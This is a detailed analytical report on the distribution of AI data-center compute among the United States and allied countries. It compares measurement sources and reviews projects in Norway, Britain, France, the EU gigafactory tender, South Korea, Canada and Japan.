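A simple example shows how far this can distort national shares. Epoch AI's summary of the database does not break its compute down by country, so suppose that 90% of it is American. With 46% coverage, American sites in the database would have 41% of the world's compute and foreign sites 5%. If the United States really has 72% of the world's compute, as the customs estimate suggests, the database would cover nearly 60% of American compute but only about 16% of the compute elsewhere. Treating the listed sites as the whole world would then put the combined share of all other countries at 10% instead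 of 28%.

Sites in allied countries are easier to miss. Epoch AI's database lacks many data centers smaller than 100 MW, and allied sites can be well below that size, like CoreWeave's in Norway. Local governments in the United States often put permits online, but practice varies more elsewhere. The database also mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. To compensate, Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States.

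Because Epoch AI is still expanding its foreign coverage, the allied share of the database could rise from one version to the next without any new construction in allied countries. In the three days from 27 to 30 November 2026, the database grew from 96 to 99 sites and from 15.1 to 15.7 GW of total IT power. Half of the added power came from a higher figure for one American site, Colossus 2.

The database is more useful for single sites, since an estimate for one site does not depend on finding all the others. On 27 November, the largest site it listed outside the United States was DayOne Nusajaya in Johor, Malaysia, with 473 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI. It was the fifth-largest in the world, and Malaysia is not a US ally.

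### All data centers, cloud regions and electricity

Broader measures include computing that has nothing to do with AI, and they make allied countries look much larger. In March 2024, Cloudscene, a directory of data centers, listed about 5,400 in the United States, 520 in Germany, 510 in Britain, 450 in China, 320 in France and 300 in the Netherlands.

A count of data centers ignores their size, so a small server hall in Frankfurt adds as much to the total as Colossus 2. Counts of AI clusters have the same problem. TRG's ranking lists 230 clusters in China and 187 in the United States, although the American ones have several times as much compute.

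Counting *cloud regions* comes closer to measuring AI capacity. A cloud region is a group of data centers in one area from which a cloud company sells its services. Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins looked at which regions of the major cloud companies offered AI chips, and distinguished countries with chips suited to training from those with only older chips, better suited to inference. Their map shows where customers can rent AI chips but not how many there are, so a region with a few thousand chips looks the same as one with a hundred thousand. It also leaves out clusters that companies keep for their own use, as Meta does.

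Cloud companies also spread their regions across many countries because customers want short delays and some must keep their data within national borders. Europe, Japan and Canada therefore have many regions, even if the companies put most of their AI chips in the United States.

Electricity use does account for size. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* estimates that in 2024 the United States used 45% of the electricity consumed by the world's data centers, China 25% and Europe 15%. Europe's share alone is close to the 18% of AI compute that customs data imply for all countries outside the United States and China combined. The table shows how much China and Europe have under each measure for every 100 units in the United States.

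| Measure | Date | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of known AI clusters (H100e) | March 2025 | 100 | 13 | 6 (EU only) |
| Electricity used by all data centers | 2024 | 100 | 56 | 33 |
| Number of all data centers | March 2024 | 100 | 8 | 31 (Germany, Britain, France and the Netherlands) |

Europe's size relative to the United States looks five times as large when measured by data center electricity or buildings as when measured by AI compute. Most data centers in 2024 mainly ran websites, company software and storage. Companies had built up that capacity over decades, often close to their users, and Europe has many users. The largest AI clusters are newer, and the companies that built them are mostly American and chose sites in the United States.

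Estimates based on electricity also overstate the compute of countries with less efficient chips. Huawei's data center in Horinger, in northern China, has 170 MW of IT power and about 81,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 14% of the power of Colossus 2 but only 5% of its compute. The effect is probably smaller in allied countries, which can buy Nvidia's newest chips, but it applies to their older public supercomputers.

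Europe could therefore use 15% of the world's data center electricity and still have a much smaller share of AI compute. Suppose that AI used 20% of that electricity, and that Europe accounted for 5% of the AI use and 17.5% of the rest. Europe's overall share would then be 15%. If AI grew to half of the total and both European shares stayed the same, the overall share would fall to about 11%, even if no data center in Europe closed.

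## AI capacity in Britain and the rest of Europe

Europe's data centers had about 14.8 GW of IT power in 2025, up from 10.5 GW in 2023, according to MSP Channel's *The evolution of Europe's data centre landscape*. Most of that capacity serves ordinary computing. The most detailed public count of the AI part comes from Europe 2031, a scenario about how Europe might fare as AI advances. Its *Compute Forecast*, last updated in June 2026, puts Europe's AI capacity at about 2 GW by the end of 2026 and almost 21 GW by 2031. The 2031 figure depends largely on projects that are still only planned.

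### How Europe 2031 built its database

No complete public list of European AI data centers exists, so the project compiled its own, covering publicly known or announced AI sites of at least 10 MW. It searched company press releases, industry publications, national and local newspapers, and datasets such as Epoch AI's list of GPU clusters. The project went through this material several times but may have missed some sites. A 10 MW site filled with Nvidia B200 chips would hold about 4,800 of them, or 12,000 H100e, so the threshold is low enough to include many sites that Epoch AI's satellite database misses.

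The forecast adds up these sites and assumes that developers will build most of what they have announced. It gives its totals in gigawatts without specifying whether they measure IT power or total facility power.

The forecast could be too high if developers abandon announced projects, or too low because other plans are not yet public. In June 2026, five days after the forecast's last update, the Norwegian technology site Digi.no reported that the British company Nscale wanted to build up to 1 GW of data centre capacity at Hemnes, in northern Norway (Valle, 2026, *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland*).

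The database also leaves out general-purpose data centers that host some AI chips. Europe 2031 expects their AI capacity to be small by comparison, but this could change quickly. According to OVHcloud's *AI Gigafactory*, the French cloud company has 250 MW in its data centers that it could use for AI chips immediately. Filling all of it would add an eighth to the 2 GW.

The forecast for 2031 rose substantially just before publication. In a May 2026 draft, which appears in an earlier copy of Europe 2031, the forecast was 2.3 GW for the end of 2026 and just over 17 GW for 2031, with France accounting for 24% of the 2031 total. The June version puts France's share at 37%. France's capacity rose from about 4.1 GW to 7.8 GW, while the rest of Europe stayed at about 13 GW. Nearly the whole increase therefore came from French projects, and a few large announcements or reclassifications could account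 for it.

An older industry forecast also makes 21 GW look high. S&P Global's *European data center power demand to double by 2030, straining grids* (2025) predicts that the power supplied to all European data centers, including those that mine cryptocurrency, will grow by about 15 GW, from 21.3 GW at the end of 2025 to 36 GW in 2030. Europe 2031 forecasts that AI sites alone will add about 19 GW between the end of 2026 and 2031. The periods differ by a year, and developers have announced many projects since S&P Global published its forecast in July 2025. Even so, both forecasts can be right only if a lot of construction finishes in 2031 or AI replaces other computing in existing buildings.

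### Capacity by country and stage

Europe 2031 says most of Europe's AI compute is now in the Nordic countries. It expects France to have 37% of the total by 2031, and Norway and Germany 9% each. The table lists figures for individual countries, with the date of each. Øvrebø's figure is IT power; the others are as developers or news reports give them. "Not found" means no reliable figure turned up, not that capacity is zero. The last column includes all stages, so it should not be added to the others.

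| Country | Operating | Under construction | Announced, permitted or financed | Europe 2031's projection for 2031 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Not found | Not found | Loughton, 50 MW, without grid power until the 2030s (October 2026); Stargate UK, paused (April 2026) | Site above 500 MW |
| France | Not found | Not found | Fouju, 1.4 GW (July 2026); 13,800 chips for Mistral (March 2026) | About 7.8 GW |
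| Germany | JUPITER supercomputer, MW not found (July 2026) | Not found | Government seeks an EU gigafactory (July 2026) | About 1.9 GW, with a site above 500 MW |
| Norway | Øvrebø, 42 MW (August 2026); Glomfjord, 6.4 MW (October 2026) | Narvik, 100 MW (September 2026); rest of Glomfjord, 23.6 MW (October 2026) | Hemnes, up to 1 GW (June 2026); another 140 MW site (September 2026) | About 1.9 GW, with a site above 500 MW |
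| Other Nordic countries | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Netherlands | Not found | Not found | Not found | Site above 500 MW |
| Portugal | Not found | Not found | Sines, present state not found | Gigawatt-scale site |
| Italy | No major known site (June 2026) | Not found | Government pledge for an EU gigafactory (September 2026) | Site above 500 MW |
| Spain | Not found | Not found | Bid for an EU gigafactory (November 2026) | Not found |
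| All Europe | About 2 GW, projected for the end of 2026 | Not found | Not found | Almost 21 GW |

Only two operating sites have figures in megawatts, and together they account for 48 MW of the 2 GW. The European total is therefore much better supported than any split between countries, and any figure for current capacity in Germany or Spain would need its own evidence.

### Less compute than one campus in Indiana

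All the major publicly reported AI data centers in Europe combined appear to have less computing power than Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which runs models for Anthropic, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). The report also finds no major concentration of AI chips operating in Italy and puts the EU's share of the world's AI compute below 5%.

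That comparison covers only major sites that companies or governments have reported, not all of Europe's AI compute. If the 2 GW figure in Europe 2031 is total facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4, Europe would have about 1.4 GW of IT power at the end of 2026. That would be 1.1 million H100e at New Carlisle's ratio of compute to power, or 1.7 million at the Øvrebø site's higher ratio. Epoch AI puts the New Carlisle campus in Indiana at 818,000 H100e, so all of Europe would have 1.4 to 2.1 times as much compute as that campus.

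Both estimates could be correct. The Carnegie report appeared in June, when some of the capacity that Europe 2031 forecasts for December was not yet running, and many of Europe's AI chips are in sites too small to count as major. Even by the higher estimate, Europe's entire AI capacity equals about two campuses the size of New Carlisle, spread over many smaller sites.

### Narvik after OpenAI stepped back

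Norway has the best-documented European projects, and they show how much construction can differ from what was announced. In July 2025 OpenAI, Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker announced Stargate Norway, a site at Narvik named after OpenAI's US data center program. They planned to install 100,000 Nvidia chips there by the end of 2026, starting with 230 MW of capacity and later expanding to 520 MW, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*.

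In April 2026 Nscale said that Microsoft would instead rent more than 30,000 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips at Narvik, starting in 2027. OpenAI had never closed its own deal for the site, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity*. OpenAI told ITPro that it was "moving ahead with our plans in Norway" and would use the capacity through Microsoft. The Stargate name seems to have been dropped, but OpenAI may still run its models at Narvik.

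The contractor Hent first had an order for one 25 MW building, but by September 2026 it had contracts for three buildings totalling 100 MW, as Fenstad (2026) reports in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*. Work has started and Hent plans to finish in 2027, so Epoch AI's projection of 92 MW of IT power by the end of 2026 looks early. If the projection is right about the chips, the first phase will have about five times as much compute as Øvrebø and a third as much as New Carlisle.

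In September 2026 Norway's energy regulator, NVE, warned Nscale that it could be fined because, in NVE's view, the company had started building the project without submitting a required analysis of how others could use the site's waste heat (Teknisk Ukeblad's *NVE gir Nscale varsel om tvangsmulkt* (2026)).

Nscale's smaller site at Glomfjord, farther south, is about six months late. In October 2026 only 6.4 of its planned 30 MW were running, according to The Business Times' *Microsoft scraps UK data centre deal with Nscale, Telegraph says*. ServerNews' *Сдача ЦОД Nscale в норвежском Глом-фьорде отложена на полгода* (2026) reports that sources familiar with the project blame construction delays, restrictions by local authorities, a transformer fire and leaks in the cooling system.

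The larger Norwegian plans depend on the grid. Nscale has applied to the grid operator, Statnett, for 1 GW in the Helgeland region, where Hemnes lies, and for 140 MW at another site. Valle reports that the queue for power in Helgeland is already full, so the gigawatt campus can go ahead only if other applicants drop out. Europe 2031 projects about 1.9 GW for all of Norway in 2031.

### Britain's paused and delayed sites

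Two flagship British AI projects date from President Trump's state visit in September 2025, when American technology companies pledged to invest about $42 billion in Britain. One was Stargate UK, a venture of OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale. The other was a data center that Nscale planned for Microsoft at Loughton, on the edge of London.

OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April 2026, blaming energy prices and the regulatory environment, according to ITPro. OpenAI says it is still exploring the project, and Google has reportedly agreed to rent capacity at an Nscale site in west London, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit*.

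Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, presented the Loughton site as Britain's largest supercomputer. It was to have 23,040 Nvidia GB300 chips and 50 MW of power, which Nscale could later raise to 90 MW. If a GB300 has about the same computing power as a B200, the chips would equal roughly 58,000 H100e, or about 7% of New Carlisle's computing capacity.

Nscale planned to open the site at the end of 2026, then postponed the opening to 2027. In March 2026 the land was still a scaffolding yard, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay*. The local council granted planning permission in mid-2026, after the investment minister wrote to its chief executive urging approval. But the local grid operator told Nscale not to expect enough power until the early 2030s, and Microsoft withdrew in October.

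Orru's *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale U.K. data-center deal over power-supply issues* attributes Microsoft's withdrawal to power, but IBTimes UK notes that neither company had publicly made that link. Microsoft said only that its decision concerned a single site. Nscale still wants to build at Loughton and was reportedly discussing gas-powered fuel cells with the American supplier Bloom Energy. These would let Nscale generate electricity without waiting for the grid.

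At Loughton the government helped get planning permission, but the project stalled anyway. In June 2026 the energy regulator, Ofgem, counted 315 data centers waiting for a grid connection, with a combined demand of 73 GW, according to TechRadar. That is 3.5 times the AI capacity that Europe 2031 forecasts for the whole continent in 2031, so most of the queue will probably never become AI data centers, but it still delays the serious projects. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate *time to power*, the time from a project's approval to its first running chips, at 34 months in Britain and 24 in the United States. In Scotland a grid connection alone takes roughly three years, and elsewhere in Britain it can take five or more.

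The British government has responded by creating AI Growth Zones, where it promises developers faster planning decisions and better access to the grid. Designating a site makes it easier to develop but adds no capacity until someone builds there. We found no reliable figure for the megawatts operating in the zones.

Nscale is behind most of the sites in this account, including Narvik, Glomfjord and Loughton, and OpenAI planned to rent chips from it for Stargate UK. The company was founded in 2024 and was preparing to sell shares to the public in October 2026, when investors had grown wary of AI cloud companies with heavy debts. If it could not raise the money, projects in both Britain and Norway would suffer.

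The delays matter less for Europe's total today. Loughton, the unfinished part of Glomfjord and the three Narvik buildings add up to about 174 MW. If Europe 2031 counted all of them as running by the end of 2026, its 2 GW estimate would be about 9% too high.

### Gigawatt campuses in France and Portugal

The largest French project, Campus IA, is planned to have eleven data centers and about 1.4 GW of capacity on 90 hectares of farmland at Fouju, a village southeast of Paris. The prefect, who represents the national government in the area, approved it on 29 July 2026, according to Lautier, in *Nvidia et Mistral veulent un datacenter IA géant en Seine-et-Marne*. Its backers are the French AI company Mistral, Nvidia, the French state investment bank Bpifrance and MGX, an investment fund from the United Arab Emirates. They put the cost at €50 billion.

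Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears* reports that the regional environmental authority called the scale of the campus "extraordinary". Opponents, whose petition has 50,000 signatures, say the site would release as much heat as 200,000 homes and raise local temperatures by about 2°C. They also object that the public consultation lasted only a month. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that getting power to a data centre takes two to three years in most of the countries they studied, apparently including France. If that period began with the prefect's approval, the first chips at Fouju would start running between mid-2028 and mid-2029, or later if opponents delay construction.

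Fouju would provide less than a fifth of the 7.8 GW that Europe 2031 forecasts for France by 2031. The remaining 6.4 GW depends on several more projects of Fouju's size, or many smaller ones, staying on schedule. The French figure is also the one that jumped between the two versions of the forecast. France could rank first with much less, because Europe 2031 forecasts only about 1.9 GW each for Norway and Germany.

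Mistral is also building capacity on a smaller scale. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million (€722 million) to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips for its own data center, as Laurent (2026) reports in *Mistral réunit 722 millions d'euros pour financer l'achat de 13 800 GPU*. If the chips are of the B200's generation, they equal about 35,000 H100e, less than the CoreWeave site in Norway. The loan is about €52,000 per chip, well above the price of a B200 alone, so it probably also pays for servers and networking.

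Portugal's gigawatt-scale project is at Sines, on the Atlantic coast. Europe 2031 projects from announced plans that it will be among the continent's largest AI clusters in 2031, but this does not show how much of the site is running now. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect Europe's and Australia's gigawatt projects to match, at best, what the leading American companies built years earlier.

### The EU's AI gigafactories

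The European Commission, the EU's executive, has its own plan for large sites, called *AI gigafactories*, meant to let researchers and startups train very large models. In June 2025 it received 76 non-binding expressions of interest. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips that month. By December Abilene was running an estimated 100,000 chips on more than 200 MW, while the Commission was still preparing its formal call for bids, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

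The EU's tender for AI gigafactories opened on 30 July 2026. It covers up to seven sites, a number the EU had raised because of strong interest, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. Three would be large and four medium-sized. Each medium site must have at least three times the computing power of JUPITER, the German machine that is Europe's largest public supercomputer, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Europa zbuduje siedem gigafabryk AI. Polska chce zgarnąć jedną z nich*. Germany's research ministry describes the planned sites as having more than 100,000 AI chips each. EuroHPC, the joint body of the EU and its member states that runs the tender, had 19 smaller "AI factories" in development in July 2026, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026).

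EuroHPC and 18 member states would buy computing time from the winning consortia in advance, giving private investors a guaranteed customer, but would not own the sites. The EU would contribute up to €500 million to each site in one category and up to €1 billion in the other, and the Commission hopes to raise more than €30 billion in total, including at least €20 billion from private investors, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

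If all seven sites received the maximum, the EU would pay €5 billion, and member states, which have to match its contribution, would pay another €5 billion. By the end of July, 18 governments had pledged about €3 billion and nine had pledged nothing, according to a Politico report cited in Antena 3's *UE este gata să investiască miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*. France, Denmark, Poland and the Czech Republic each promised €100 million for a medium site, and Portugal, Spain, Germany, Italy and Greece planned €200 million for a large one. The Dutch government said it had no room in its budget.

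Even the EU's part is mostly uncommitted. Only about €1 billion of the €30 billion had been committed when the call opened (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*). EuroHPC expects most of the public money to come from the EU budget that starts in 2028.

The Netherlands and Romania are among the nine governments that pledged nothing, yet Europe 2031 expects both to host sites above 500 MW by 2031. Private developers will probably decide how much AI capacity Europe gets, whatever happens to the gigafactories. At the price per chip implied by Mistral's loan, €30 billion spent entirely on chips would buy about 570,000, or some 80,000 for each of the seven sites. If they were B200s, they would need about 1.2 GW of IT power, around 6% of the capacity that Europe 2031 projects for 2031. Newer chips would change these figures, but probably not enough to make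 the gigafactories a large part of the total.

At the end of November 2026 the EU had not chosen any sites. Bids were due on 12 November, but EuroHPC extended the deadline to 30 December for the category in which Spain is bidding. The Spanish consortium includes the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, Telefónica, the construction company ACS and the AI company Multiverse Computing. The Commission plans to pick the winners in early 2027 and wants construction to begin that year.

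EuroHPC expects the sites to start operating within 18 months of selection, which would be in the second half of 2028, three years after the 76 expressions of interest. That schedule is tight, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the typical time to power for a 100 MW site at 24 months in the United States and 42 in Germany. Rzeczpospolita reports that a Polish industry association found that data center projects in Poland take about 49 months on average, including 25 months of waiting for official decisions and appeals. The Polish figure covers the whole process, so it is not directly comparable with the others. A consortium could still meet the deadline if it already has a permitted site with a grid connection, or opens a small first phase.

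OVHcloud, which could have been a natural bidder, objects to the gigafactory design. It argues that no single European country has enough customers to pay for a site of this size. It also considers a single location outdated, because only the first stage of training needs all the chips together, and inference works better from several independent sites. The company sells cloud services from data centers in several countries, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. The rules are also more flexible than OVHcloud describes, since both El Derecho and Rzeczpospolita report that a consortium may spread a gigafactory over several countries.

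## AI capacity in Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia

Developers in Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia have announced AI data centers of up to several gigawatts each, but very little of that capacity is running. Canada has a trustworthy national total, a consultancy's estimate of 0.3 GW, but the other three countries have none.

The table lists known projects by stage, on the same terms as the European table. Southgate Melbourne's figure is IT power, but most of the other sources don't specify the type of power. Plans within a cell can overlap, so the cells don't add up to national totals.

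| Country | Operating | Under construction | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | No major site known (June 2026) | Donghae, first phase of 1.2 GW (November 2026); Ulsan, 103 MW (November 2026); National AI Computing Center, MW not found (August 2026) | Donghae, another 1.2 GW (November 2026); Ulsan, almost 900 MW more (November 2026); Haenam, 3 GW (2026); Gunsan, 300 MW (February 2026); two OpenAI sites, 20 MW each (February 2026) |
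| Canada | About 0.3 GW in total (2026) | Sherwood, 300 MW, with work due to start in spring 2026 (March 2026) | 3.5–4 GW in total (2026); Wonder Valley, 7.5 GW (October 2025) |
| Japan | KDDI's Sakai site, 48 MW (January 2026) | SoftBank's Tomakomai, first 50 MW, and SoftBank's Sakai, 140 MW (2026) | Tomakomai, more than 300 MW in all (May 2025); Akita, up to 500 MW (August 2026); Noetra, 27,500 chips (September 2026) |
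| Australia (variant) | Southgate Melbourne, 41 MW (August 2026) | Southgate's Tasmanian site, MW not found (October 2025) | Southgate, up to 1.6 GW in all (2025); Sydney S7, 550 MW (December 2025) |

### South Korea

Europe 2031 lists two gigawatt-scale projects announced in South Korea as of June 2026, one of 3 GW and one of 1 GW. That month, Phillips-Robins and colleagues listed South Korea among US allies with no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. Both can be true, because none of Korea's gigawatt projects had reached its planned opening date.

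South Korea's operating AI capacity is probably in the tens of megawatts, or the low hundreds if American cloud companies and Korean internet companies hold many undisclosed chips. New Kerala's *SK's AI Megaproject*, a reposted news story from around the time of the APEC summit in late 2025, says that a planned data center with 60,000 chips would have 60 times SK Telecom's capacity. That implies that the country's largest mobile operator had only about 1,000 chips. The builders described the same 103 MW project as the country's largest AI data center, so any existing site must be smaller.

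The 1 GW entry in Europe 2031's list is probably this project, in the southeastern port city of Ulsan. SK Group, the conglomerate that owns SK Telecom, is building it with Amazon Web Services (AWS). iTnews Asia's *SK Group and AWS to build South Korea's largest AI data centre* gives a schedule of 41 MW by November 2027 and 103 MW by February 2029. When President Lee Jae Myung visited the site in November 2026, SK's chairman still gave 103 MW for 2029, with almost 900 MW to follow at some later date, according to Soha's *Hàn Quốc đầu tư hàng tỷ USD vào trung tâm dữ liệu*. BTW Media reports that a 1 GW facility at Ulsan will enter service in 2027, but SK's schedule has only about 4% of that capacity in service that year. With chips of the B200's generation, 103 MW of IT power would provide about 125,000 H100e, or 15% of the compute at New Carlisle, Indiana.

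The 3 GW entry matches a project in Haenam, a county in the far southwest, by the developer Fir Hills and the provincial government. Blackridge Research's *Top 5 Largest Data Center Projects in South Korea*, a commercial blog post, lists it as under construction. However, in November 2026 Korea JoongAng Daily's *GS breaks ground on 30 trillion won AI data center in Donghae* described a different site as the first gigawatt-scale AI data center to begin construction under the government's "mega projects" programme. So work on the 3 GW project is either outside that programme or has not really begun.

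The Donghae site, on South Korea's east coast, is newer than Europe 2031's list. GS Group, a conglomerate with energy and construction businesses, broke ground there on 28 November 2026 and plans two phases of 1.2 GW each. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the first phase will put 700 MW on a 26-hectare site and 500 MW on additional land. GS wants to finish the first 100 MW in the second quarter of 2028 and the rest of the phase by 2029. The project is well past the announcement stage, with construction permits and a completed assessment of its effect on the grid.

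The funding is less certain. The buildings for both phases would cost about 30 trillion won, and the whole project up to 120 trillion won ($90 billion) including chips and memory. Equipment would make up as much as three-quarters of the budget, and GS has not said who will buy it. Voltgrid News' *GS Breaks Ground on 1.2 GW Donghae AI Data Center* (2026) reports that the company has not named its tenants or power source. President Lee hopes for foreign customers, and at the groundbreaking he called the site a "catalyst for attracting early investment from global companies", according to The Korea Times' *Lee vows all-out efforts to lead AI race at data center groundbreaking* (2026).

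The Korean government is also buying chips, but its purchases could not fill all these buildings. It aims to have 52,000 chips by 2028 and 260,000 by 2030, according to Blackridge Research. At 2.1 kilowatts per B200, 260,000 chips would need about 550 MW of IT power. The same number of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips would need about 800 MW, based on Epoch AI's projection of about 3.1 kilowatts per chip at Narvik. Donghae's first phase alone would have about 860 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4. The rest of the announced capacity depends on private customers.

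Some of the public chips will go to the National AI Computing Center, also in Haenam, where a consortium led by Samsung SDS, Samsung's IT services company, broke ground on 3 August 2026. *South Korea Joins the Global GPU War* (Han, 2026) puts the cost at 2 trillion won, which is less than 2% of the full budget for Donghae. It also reports that the government wants to support Korean-designed AI processors at the center alongside Nvidia's.

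OpenAI's Korean plans are small by comparison. It intends to form joint ventures with Samsung SDS and SK Telecom for two data centers, in South Jeolla province and in Pohang. Each would start at 20 MW, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Accelerates Collaboration with Samsung and SK*, so together they would be about the size of the CoreWeave site in Norway. In February 2026 the science minister expected construction to start in March, but SK Telecom said the timing was still under review, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Samsung SDS and SK Telecom set to start building data centres* (2026). SGC Energy also plans to start small, with a 40 MW first phase of a 300 MW data center at Gunsan, on the west coast, according to w.media's *SGC Energy to build 300 MW AI data center in South Korea* (2026).

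SK has much larger ambitions. *Nvidia unveils AI infrastructure deals in South Korea* (2026) reports that SK Telecom and Nvidia announced a "gigawatt-scale AI Cloud" in June 2026, with the first site to open in 2027. According to BTW Media, SK Group wants 15 GW across the country by 2035 and estimates the cost of each gigawatt at 70 trillion won ($45.6 billion). All 15 would cost about $680 billion, close to the little over $700 billion that Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) expects five of the largest American technology companies to spend in total in 2026. SK plans to bring in partners and sign long-term contracts with customers, and the 15 GW will remain only a target until it does.

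Electricity largely determines where the Korean sites go. GS chose Donghae partly for the region's abundant power generation, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea seeks to turn AI data center investment into new export* (2026), and the government is steering projects away from Seoul to spread growth around the country. GS estimates that building Donghae's first phase will take a cumulative workforce of about 70,000. A week before Donghae broke ground, Lee promised government help with a shortage of construction workers for such sites, according to The Korea Times' *Lee visits AI data center construction site in Ulsan* (2026).

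### Canada

The consultancy BCG puts Canada's AI data center capacity at 0.3 GW in 2026 and its planned capacity at 3.5 to 4 GW. If BCG means IT power, 0.3 GW would be 240,000 to 360,000 H100e at the ratios of compute to power at New Carlisle and Øvrebø. If it means total facility power, the figure could be as low as 170,000. The Logic, a Canadian business publication that has mapped 309 operating and proposed sites, reports that existing Canadian data centers are usually under 100 MW, so the 0.3 GW is probably spread over many of them.

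Europe 2031 lists two unnamed Canadian projects, of 2.4 GW and 1.2 GW. Neither matches the largest proposal, Wonder Valley in Alberta, which the investor Kevin O'Leary is promoting. Blackridge Research's *Top 8 Upcoming Data Centers in Canada 2026* puts Wonder Valley at 7.5 GW, six times the IT power of the largest AI data center now running anywhere. The two unnamed projects total 3.6 GW, about the same as BCG's figure for Canada's whole pipeline. If BCG counted them, nearly all the planned capacity in its figure depends on two developers. Either way, BCG must have left out most of Wonder Valley, which alone is about twice the size of that pipeline.

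Leaving Wonder Valley out of the pipeline seems sensible given BCG's demand estimates. BCG estimates that Canadian users will need about 1.3 GW by 2030, and that Canada could serve foreign customers with another 1.7 GW in a conservative case or 6.7 GW in a high one, for a total of 3 GW or 8 GW. Developers have already planned more than the conservative total. Adding Wonder Valley would bring the pipeline to at least 11 GW, which exceeds even the high total. Canada's larger proposals therefore depend on winning foreign customers, and most of the obvious candidates are American.

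In March 2026 Bell, one of Canada's main telephone companies, announced a 300 MW data center in Sherwood, Saskatchewan, just outside Regina, which it will lease to the American companies Cerebras and CoreWeave (Hemmadi 2026). Cerebras will take about 160 MW and CoreWeave about 140 MW (Particle, *Bell to Build $1.7 Billion, 300‑Megawatt AI Data Centre Near Regina*). Both will install their own hardware, so Bell's C$1.7 billion pays for the building and its power and cooling. Bell expects the first capacity to be running in the first half of 2027. Cerebras designs its own chips, so any estimate of the site's capacity in H100 equivalents based on Nvidia's power figures would be unreliable.

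Sherwood is part of a larger plan by Bell, which has a target of 800 MW and has sold more than two-fifths of it (over 320 MW) in advance, according to The Logic. If those sales include Sherwood, two American tenants account for nearly all of them. The rest of the plan depends on 500 MW of hydroelectric power in British Columbia. In 2025 Bell planned six facilities there, two of which were to open that year, according to Green Street News.

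The federal government wants some capacity under Canadian control, but it started from a weak position. In 2024 Canada had the least publicly available computing performance in the G7, half as much as Britain, the next lowest, according to The Dais' *Can Canada Compute* (2024). The government adopted a Sovereign AI Compute Strategy in 2025 and a broader AI strategy in 2026, which together provide billions of dollars in funding. Blackridge Research reports US$700 million for commercial AI data centers, or about US$500 million if the figure is actually in Canadian dollars. Either amount is small relative to the cost of building several gigawatts of capacity.

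Canada's artificial intelligence minister, Evan Solomon, said in May 2026 that the government and the telephone company TELUS were "advancing work" on large-scale capacity under a federal programme for sovereign data centers (Government of Canada, 2026). That wording describes preparation, so the TELUS project does not yet belong in the table's construction column.

Canada's advantage is that data centers there can get power quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the lifetime value of a 100 MW AI data center in ten countries, and Canada came third or fourth, behind the United Arab Emirates and the United States. South Korea and Australia came outside the top five, and the model did not cover Japan. The ranking depends mainly on how long a site takes to get power. For an American site of that size, a one-year delay costs about $550 million, or 5.5% of its value, which is more than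 doubling the price of electricity would cost.

### Japan

Japanese projects are smaller than Korean ones but further along. KDDI, a telephone company, opened a 48 MW AI data center in Sakai, near Osaka, in January 2026. It had bought the site, part of a former Sharp LCD factory, less than ten months earlier (Caillavet, 2026, *Japan's KDDI Launches Service at 48MW Osaka AI Data Centre*). Old factories usually have strong grid connections, which may explain the speed. Europe 2031 predicts that Germany and Poland will reuse industrial sites for the same reason.

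SoftBank, a rival telephone and technology group, owns the larger part of the Sharp site, which it bought for about ¥100 billion to turn into a data center for OpenAI. SoftBank aims to open 140 MW there in fiscal year 2027, which ends in March 2028. Baxtel's *SoftBank* gives the planned compute as about 110 exaflops, or 110 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, without specifying the precision. That equals roughly 110,000 H100e at 16-bit precision, where an H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations per second, but only about 56,000 at 8-bit precision. The 16-bit reading is more plausible because it is closer to the number of chips the site could power. The 140 MW is the power the site can receive, which at a peak PUE of 1.4 leaves 100 MW for the servers, enough for about 120,000 H100e at Øvrebø's ratio.

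SoftBank is also building at Tomakomai, in Hokkaido, partly to relieve the concentration of data centers around Tokyo and Osaka. It plans to open the first 50 MW by March 2027 and to exceed 300 MW in total (SoftBank, 2025). The site has room for 1 GW, according to Blackridge Research's *Top 5 Largest Data Center Projects in Japan*, but SoftBank has not scheduled an expansion to that size. Estimates for the next year or two should count only the 50 MW.

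SoftBank planned to start renting out computing time on Nvidia GB200 chips in October 2026 but did not say which of its data centers would house them (Oladimeji 2026). Introl, a company that installs such hardware, reports in *Japan AI Infrastructure* that SoftBank was aiming for more than 10,000 chips with a total of 13.7 exaflops. That is about 14,000 H100e if the exaflop figure is for 16-bit precision.

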